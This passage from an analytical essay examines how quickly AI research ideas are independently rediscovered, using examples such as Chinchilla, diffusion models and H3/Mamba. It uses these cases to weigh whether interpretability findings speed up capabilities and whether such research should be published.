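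It is uncertain how long the others would have taken without the hint. DeepSeek had published a reinforcement-learning method for maths problems in February 2024, seven months before o1, and later used it for R1, which suggests it was already heading in the same direction. But Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had made progress on mathematical reasoning in a project called Q*. If that was an early version of o1, as many people believe, OpenAI was ahead for at least ten months before it announced o1, and no competitor released anything comparable in that time.

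### Ideas that the field was slow to find or use

Important ideas aren't always ready to be found by several groups at once, since large mistakes can last for years. Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and training text stood from January 2020 until DeepMind published the Chinchilla paper in March 2022. During those 26 months, OpenAI, DeepMind, and Microsoft with Nvidia all trained very large models on only about 300 billion tokens each, although the error meant that the largest runs used several times the necessary compute.

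DeepMind made the correction without new theory, by training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and checking which combinations did best. It blamed the earlier mistake mainly on how Kaplan's team had lowered the learning rate, which is the size of the steps in training. Later studies put more weight on other details, such as how Kaplan's team had counted the parameters of small models.

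Several well-funded groups could have run these experiments and had a strong financial reason to. They may have trusted a careful paper from a leading laboratory, or not wanted to use compute on a question that seemed settled. Somebody may also have found the error earlier and kept quiet. But as far as is publicly known, only one group found the idea in the two years it was available, even though it was worth a great deal of money.

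To train a diffusion model, developers gradually add noise to images until only noise is left, and teach a network to reverse the process. The network can then turn pure noise into a new image. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the method in March 2015, but few people used it until Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel produced excellent pictures with it in June 2020. Popular image generators such as Stable Diffusion followed in 2022.

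Computing power explains only part of this wait. The 2020 team trained its model for small images in about half a day, on hardware comparable to eight of Nvidia's V100 chips, which had been on sale since 2017. At the time, most researchers were working on a rival method that produced better pictures, and the 2015 results gave them little reason to switch.

Merton noted that discoveries often go unnoticed until someone makes them again, so a second discovery can be useful even if it adds nothing new. Something like this happened with diffusion models. They were first published in 2015, but in practice the field depended on people who came to the idea later. In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon at Stanford developed a closely related method from a different starting point, and in 2020 "Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models" drew on both.

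### Why the gaps we see are short

The gaps of 27 and 64 days are weak evidence that AI ideas usually have a second discoverer within weeks, because we would see mostly short gaps even if that weren't true. Suppose a second group would have needed two more years to find an idea. Its members would read the first group's paper within a week or so, and could no longer discover the idea independently. Only groups that had almost finished by then can still show that they found it themselves.

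When a laboratory keeps a method secret, others can still find it independently, and publication doesn't cut short the time between the discoveries. But outsiders can't measure that time. They can't tell whether five companies have found the same trick, each believing that it has an advantage, or one company has a method that nobody else has come close to.

Secrecy may also make multiple discovery rarer, because people who read the same papers tend to work on the same problems. During the First World War, scientists on opposite sides largely lost access to each other's journals. Clancy describes a study that found the topics of the two sides' papers grew less similar each year until the war ended. In the Cold War, some Soviet mathematics remained unknown in America for decades. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet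 researchers had worked a lot on problems like it.

AI laboratories are much less isolated from each other than Soviet and American mathematicians were, since their staff change jobs and anyone can try their products. A missing idea also needn't slow a field down much if researchers find other ideas to work on. Clancy says it is far from clear that the arrival of Soviet ideas greatly improved American mathematics.

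### What data would settle it

To estimate how long a typical idea would take to reappear, researchers would need to choose the ideas before they knew which had been found more than once, so they couldn't use famous coincidences. They would also need to know when each group first had the method working, which may be long before it published, and have some record of what the group had already heard about others' work.

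AI companies' internal records could be used to measure how long a method takes to reappear at other companies. A trusted outsider might choose fifty methods that improved frontier models in 2024 and ask five companies when, if ever, each first got them to work. If two companies still lacked a method two years after the other three had it, the gap for those two would be recorded as "at least two years". Leaving out such cases would make ideas look far more replaceable than they are. The survey should also record how much compute each method saved, because a short average gap could hide a few valuable methods that took years to reappear.

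AI researchers could deposit their results confidentially before publishing them, as biologists have done. A survey could find some of the cases where publication stopped others from finishing the same work, by asking researchers which projects they had abandoned after reading someone else's paper and how far they had got. Respondents would probably overestimate how close they were, so checking their answers against dated code and experiment logs would help.

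## How replaceable a single published idea is under each view

Knowing whether compute or ideas limit AI progress doesn't tell us how replaceable a single idea is. Under either view, the wait for somebody else to publish the same idea could be short or long.

| | Others would soon have found it | Others would have taken years |
|---|---|---|
| **Compute limits progress** | The best ratio of two kinds of layer | Chinchilla's correction |
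| **Ideas limit progress** | The variational autoencoder | Diffusion models |

The ratio of layer types in language models is a recent example. Several companies now mix ordinary attention layers with ones that need less compute, often in a ratio of one to three. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that three teams arrived at this ratio independently. Anyone can think of trying different ratios, but comparing them means training a model with each, so any team with enough chips is likely to get the same answer.

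Finding Chinchilla's correction also took a lot of compute, but as far as anyone knows, no other laboratory found it in the 26 months that the old rule stood.

More chips would not have produced the variational autoencoder, but two groups found it within four weeks of each other. Ideas can therefore be scarce overall even when many people could find each one.

Diffusion models needed little compute by the standards of the time, and the closely related method from Stanford came four years after the original paper. All four classifications are judgements, and someone could reasonably move Chinchilla to the bottom row, because the other laboratories had not suspected that the rule was wrong.

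### An idea's gain in months of progress

A simple model makes it easier to compare ideas. If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, an idea with a compute-equivalent gain of g is worth

M = 12 × ln g / ln G

months of ordinary progress. The table uses the illustrative rates from earlier, in which effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or threefold if only software improves.

| Gain | Growth of 15 times a year | Growth of 3 times a year |
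|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 3 days | 7 days |
| 1.3 | 5 weeks | 3 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 10 months | 25 months |

The same idea is worth more months when progress is slow.

This lead lasts only until someone else would have published the idea. Suppose a rival would have published it six months later, and effective compute is growing 15-fold a year. An idea with a gain of 1.3 then puts the field about five weeks ahead for most of those six months.

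An idea with a gain of ten months can't bring any capability forward by the full ten, because the rival would have supplied the missing method after six. Capabilities that the idea makes possible immediately arrive up to six months early, those the field reaches three months after publication arrive three months early, and those it reaches after six months arrive no earlier. In general, if an idea has a gain of M months and the rival would have published it after T months, a capability that the field reaches t months after publication arrives early by the smaller of M and T − t months.

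A rival's discovery fully replaces a published idea only if the rival publishes it too. If a laboratory finds the same method after six months and keeps it secret, the published version no longer helps that laboratory but still helps everyone else. A paper also doesn't help a laboratory that already uses the method in private.

The model also assumes that the rival's version is as good as the original. In the earlier example, the original had a gain of 2 and the substitute only 1.5, which leaves a lasting lead of five or six weeks.

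### How long the wait is under each view

**If compute is the limit**, the time it takes to find an idea depends on how many laboratories are testing ideas and in what order. Bob, in the earlier example, has a thousand proposals and can test a hundred a year. If he tests them in random order, he will reach any particular one after five years on average. If ten laboratories test the same proposals in different random orders, the first will reach it after about 11 months on average. But if that laboratory keeps it secret, each of the others will still wait about five years, so publishing the method could let most of them use it years sooner.

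More compute makes ideas easier to replace. If Bob could triple his number of tests every year, he would get through all thousand in under three years, and the average wait would fall to less than two years. He wouldn't speed up like this if tests got more expensive as fast as his budget grew, as they might if he had to run them at frontier scale.

Laboratories test the most promising proposals first. If an idea looks good to everyone, other laboratories will soon test it too, but they may take years to get to one that looks odd. People who hold the compute view are probably right that most ideas are replaceable, but their argument is weakest for surprising ideas.

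**If ideas are the limit**, how long the field would wait for someone else to publish an idea depends on how many other people would have thought of it. Sutskever complains that companies all follow one recipe. If he is right, many people would find the next step in that recipe, but few would find a departure from it.

Even a replaceable idea has some lasting value in this case, because the people who would have replaced it are scarce. Suppose ten groups each find one equally useful method a year, and these methods make up all of the field's software progress. One group keeps its method secret, and another spends the following year finding it instead of something new. The field eventually gets the method but stays one method behind, which is a tenth of a year's software progress, or about five weeks. Bob would lose much less, because finding the method himself takes only one extra test out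 of a hundred.

**If compute and ideas need each other**, publishing an idea early may not help until there is enough compute to use it. Consider a method that works only with a hundred times today's training compute. At fivefold growth a year, the field will have that much in 2.9 years. Publishing the method now achieves nothing if somebody else would have published it within two years, and lets the field use it only 1.1 years earlier if they would have taken four. If compute instead took two years to grow fivefold, the method would have to wait 5.7 years, and others would be more likely to have found it by then.

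### Why the average paper is a poor guide

A few innovations have contributed more to past AI progress than all the rest combined. The following example uses invented figures to show what this means for someone deciding whether to publish a paper. It assumes growth of 15 times a year and ignores rediscovery.

| Papers | Gain from each | Progress from each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | none | none | 0 |
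| 95 | 1.02 | 3 days | 8 months |
| 4 | 2 | 3 months | 12 months |
| 1 | 100 | 20 months | 20 months |

The thousand papers are worth about 41 months of progress, an average of a little over a day each, but no paper in the table is worth that amount. Nine out of ten are worth nothing, and the best five supply 80 per cent of the total. The average is useful to a funder or a journal that deals with hundreds of papers. It is of little use to an author, who cares about the chance that their own paper is one of the best five.

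The largest ideas may be the ones the most people are looking for. If a rival would have found the best one within six months, publishing it could bring capabilities forward by at most six months, instead of 20. That would still be far more than the three days gained from one of the 95 small improvements, even one that nobody else would have found for a decade.

Authors have some evidence about which kind of paper they have written. They can measure the gain in small models, although the earlier results on the transformer show that this can be misleading, and they may know how many others are working on the same problem. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) expect a fundamental insight into how networks work to carry more risk of speeding up AI than a technique for detecting something inside a network or further evidence for a known finding.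 They also warn that publishing five minor results without doing any harm does not show that publishing a major one will be harmless.

Suppose these signs pick out four of the five large ideas in the table and one in twenty of the other papers. They would then flag 54 papers, only four of which contain large ideas. An author with a flagged paper could reasonably say that it probably doesn't matter, and would be right 93 per cent of the time. But if everyone asked a colleague to look at flagged papers before publishing them, the check would affect about 5 per cent of papers and catch most of the important ones.

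### The dispute over publishing interpretability research

Hobbhahn and Chan wrote about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a trained network computes its answers. Many researchers in this field want to make AI safer, for instance by detecting whether a model is deceiving its users. But people who understand a system better can usually improve it too.

Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways interpretability research could improve capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. It might directly produce a better network, give someone else the idea for one, or provide tools that help developers find faults in their models more quickly. They knew of no example of the first. They knew of two papers on new network designs motivated mainly by interpretability findings, but otherwise thought existing interpretability work had led to very few improvements. They thought this might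 change as the research got better, because the understanding that makes it useful for safety would also make it useful for capabilities.

They recommended that researchers show the riskiest results to a few trusted people first and publish the rest. They argued that most of the direct safety benefit comes from a fairly small community that could get the results privately, and that nobody can take back a published idea. But secrecy makes it harder for newcomers to learn the field, for outsiders to find mistakes and for researchers to build careers.

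Some of their readers thought even this much caution was excessive. In a discussion of Gwern's influence, one doubted that he accounted for more than 1 per cent, or probably even 0.1 per cent, of the variation in AI capabilities. Another replied that this was a strange standard, since almost no individual accounts for 0.1 per cent, and that publishing norms could change the speed of capabilities research by around 10 per cent. The first reader agreed that norms could have a substantial effect, but thought the proposed ones would do more harm than good by slowing interpretability research.

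Both figures could be right, because a hundred people who each account for 0.1 per cent would together account for 10 per cent. If we read the figures as shares of a year's progress, 0.1 per cent is about nine hours and 10 per cent is about five weeks, the same as one idea with a gain of 1.3.

A norm against publishing can also make an idea much less replaceable, which a single author can't do. Suppose ten groups are looking for an idea, and each would take five years on average to find it. The first will find it after about six months on average. If one group decides in advance not to publish, the expected wait for publication rises by only three weeks. If eight groups do the same, it rises to two and a half years. As long as the others were still publishing, each of the eight could correctly say that the idea would have come out soon without it.

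This works only if the norm covers most of the people likely to find the idea. A norm among safety researchers would have little effect on an idea that dozens of capabilities researchers are also pursuing.

The relative size of the capabilities and safety fields is also an argument for safety researchers to publish. One commenter in a related discussion supposed that more than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, and that both groups are equally good at research. On those assumptions, capabilities work would speed up by less than 10 per cent even if every safety researcher switched to it. But safety research would lose half its progress if its researchers stopped publishing and worked half as fast as a result.

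On these assumptions, the estimate that norms could change the pace of AI progress by 10 per cent looks too high for a norm that covers only safety research. To have that effect, the norm would have to hold back about as much progress as its followers could produce by working on capabilities full time.

The argument is weakest in assuming that a safety researcher's work advances capabilities no more than a capabilities researcher's work does. People who disagree usually cite RLHF, which safety researchers helped develop and which made language models much more useful as products, though the commenter was sceptical of this example. The argument also relies on averages, and one unusually valuable safety paper could advance capabilities far more than its author's share of the workforce suggests.

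Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took a position between the two sides. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he guessed that interpretability research wasn't yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and that the field needed to grow, which secrecy would hinder. But he expected researchers to find serious capability improvements before they learned enough to make AI safe, and thought they would need to start working privately before they found those improvements.

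Two of the replies to Soares depend on what limits progress. One reader argued that good tools come from thousands of small improvements by their users, so keeping tools private would do more damage than hiding a single big insight. This reader would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could easily look inside their models. Another had been told that as models get more expensive, developers will find it harder to improve them by trial and error and may turn to interpretability for ideas. If so, a shortage of experimental compute would make interpretability findings more valuable.

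### Hungry Hungry Hippos

Hungry Hungry Hippos (H3) was one of the two network designs Hobbhahn and Chan had in mind. Its designers wanted to avoid a weakness of the transformer. A transformer's attention layers compare each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model (SSM) instead updates a fixed-size memory as it processes text, so its computation grows almost in proportion to the length. In 2022, SSMs were good at audio but worse than transformers at predicting text.

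Researchers at Anthropic had recently described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that came after it. They argued that these heads account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used this finding to work out what SSMs were missing. They gave small models two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a model has to recall the token that followed a special marker earlier in the text. In the recall task, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and has to answer "2". They also trained larger models, with about 125 million parameters, on web text and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

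| Design | Induction task, % | Recall task, % | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D, an earlier SSM | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces, an earlier SSM | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100 | 100 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | not given | not given | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not given | not given | 19.6 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the earlier SSMs couldn't reliably remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens from different parts of the text. They designed H3 to do both. Its output is

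Q × D(S(K) × V)

where Q, K and V are three versions of the input. S is an SSM that keeps a record of the last few tokens, and D is one that can hold information for the rest of the text. The multiplications let the layer compare tokens, so that it can store a value when it sees the right key and retrieve it when the key appears again.

On its own, H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer. But its advantage over Gated State Spaces seems to nearly disappear in a hybrid. With two attention layers added, Gated State Spaces did almost as well as H3 (last two rows of the table), presumably because attention already supplies the abilities it lacks. This matters for judging H3's influence, because the large models that now use state space layers are hybrids.

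### What became of H3

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a September 2023 forum post, discussed H3 as a real example of interpretability research helping capabilities. Its author doubted that this type of design would become the state of the art. A co-author of the earlier post on publishing replied that, as far as he knew, interpretability had produced no real advance in capabilities, and especially none that had lasted as models grew.

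Three months later came Mamba, the best-known successor to H3. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, call H3 the basis for the most well-known SSM designs. They adapted its layout and used the induction task to test their own. By 2026 companies were using layers descended from Mamba, or related to it, in very large models:

- **Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra**, released in June 2026, has 550 billion parameters. The Nemotron 3 models consist mostly of expert layers and layers from Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, with a few attention layers, as *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes.
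- **Alibaba's Qwen3.5** has up to 397 billion parameters. It uses three layers of a type called Gated DeltaNet for every attention layer, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear uses a related layer.

These layers help mainly when running the finished model because, as Raschka explains in *hybrid attention*, they avoid the growing cache that attention needs. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that its model generates text 1.6 to 5.9 times as fast as three other large open models, with similar accuracy. These are Nvidia's own figures, and the models differ in size and ran on different software. The smallest advantage was over Qwen3.5, which is also a hybrid.

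There is also some evidence of better quality. In tests by Qwen's developers, a hybrid beat an ordinary transformer on eight of nine selected benchmarks. But *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) cautions that this result doesn't show which component was responsible.

The forum reply therefore looks too pessimistic about whether such designs would last as models grew. The case study's claim about the state of the art may still have been right, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their best models for outsiders to know whether those models use these layers.

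### How much credit the interpretability findings deserve

The findings clearly influenced H3, because its designers said so. But the designers also drew on linear attention, an earlier way to reduce the compute that attention needs, and they trace the recall task to a 2016 paper that predates the work on induction heads.

The influence is weaker in Mamba. Its main innovation was selection, which lets the model decide from each token what to store and what to ignore. Gu and Dao tested it on a task in which a model has to copy certain tokens and skip the rest. An older SSM layer scored 18.3 per cent on its own and 57.0 per cent inside H3's layout. With selection and without H3's layout, the score was 97.0 per cent. Gu and Dao also show that in the simplest case, selection reduces to

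h = (1 − g) × old h + g × x

where h is the memory, x is the new input, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that the model calculates from x. This is the kind of gate that older recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, had used for years.

The link to Qwen is even less direct. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) describes Gated DeltaNet as based on Mamba-2, but Gated DeltaNet also corrects what it has stored about a token before writing something new, using a rule that dates from 1960. In *Beyond Standard LLMs*, Raschka regards Nvidia's models as SSMs with some transformer parts, but Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear as transformers with some SSM parts.

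Other people were working on the same problem. Gu had studied SSMs since before the work on induction heads, and by 2023 separate groups had built RWKV and RetNet, two other language models with a fixed-size memory. Without the interpretability findings, somebody would probably still have developed a good recurrent layer and combined it with attention, perhaps some months later.

The months-of-progress model gives a rough idea of the effect those months might have had. Suppose the findings brought the whole line of work forward by six months, and hybrid layers have a compute-equivalent gain of 2. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, the findings would have put the field about three months ahead for part of those six months, with no lead afterwards. With a gain of 1.3, the lead would be five weeks. Both gains are guesses, and the model leaves out the savings from running finished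 models more cheaply, which could matter more. Faster generation would also let a laboratory do more reasoning training and more experiments with the same chips.
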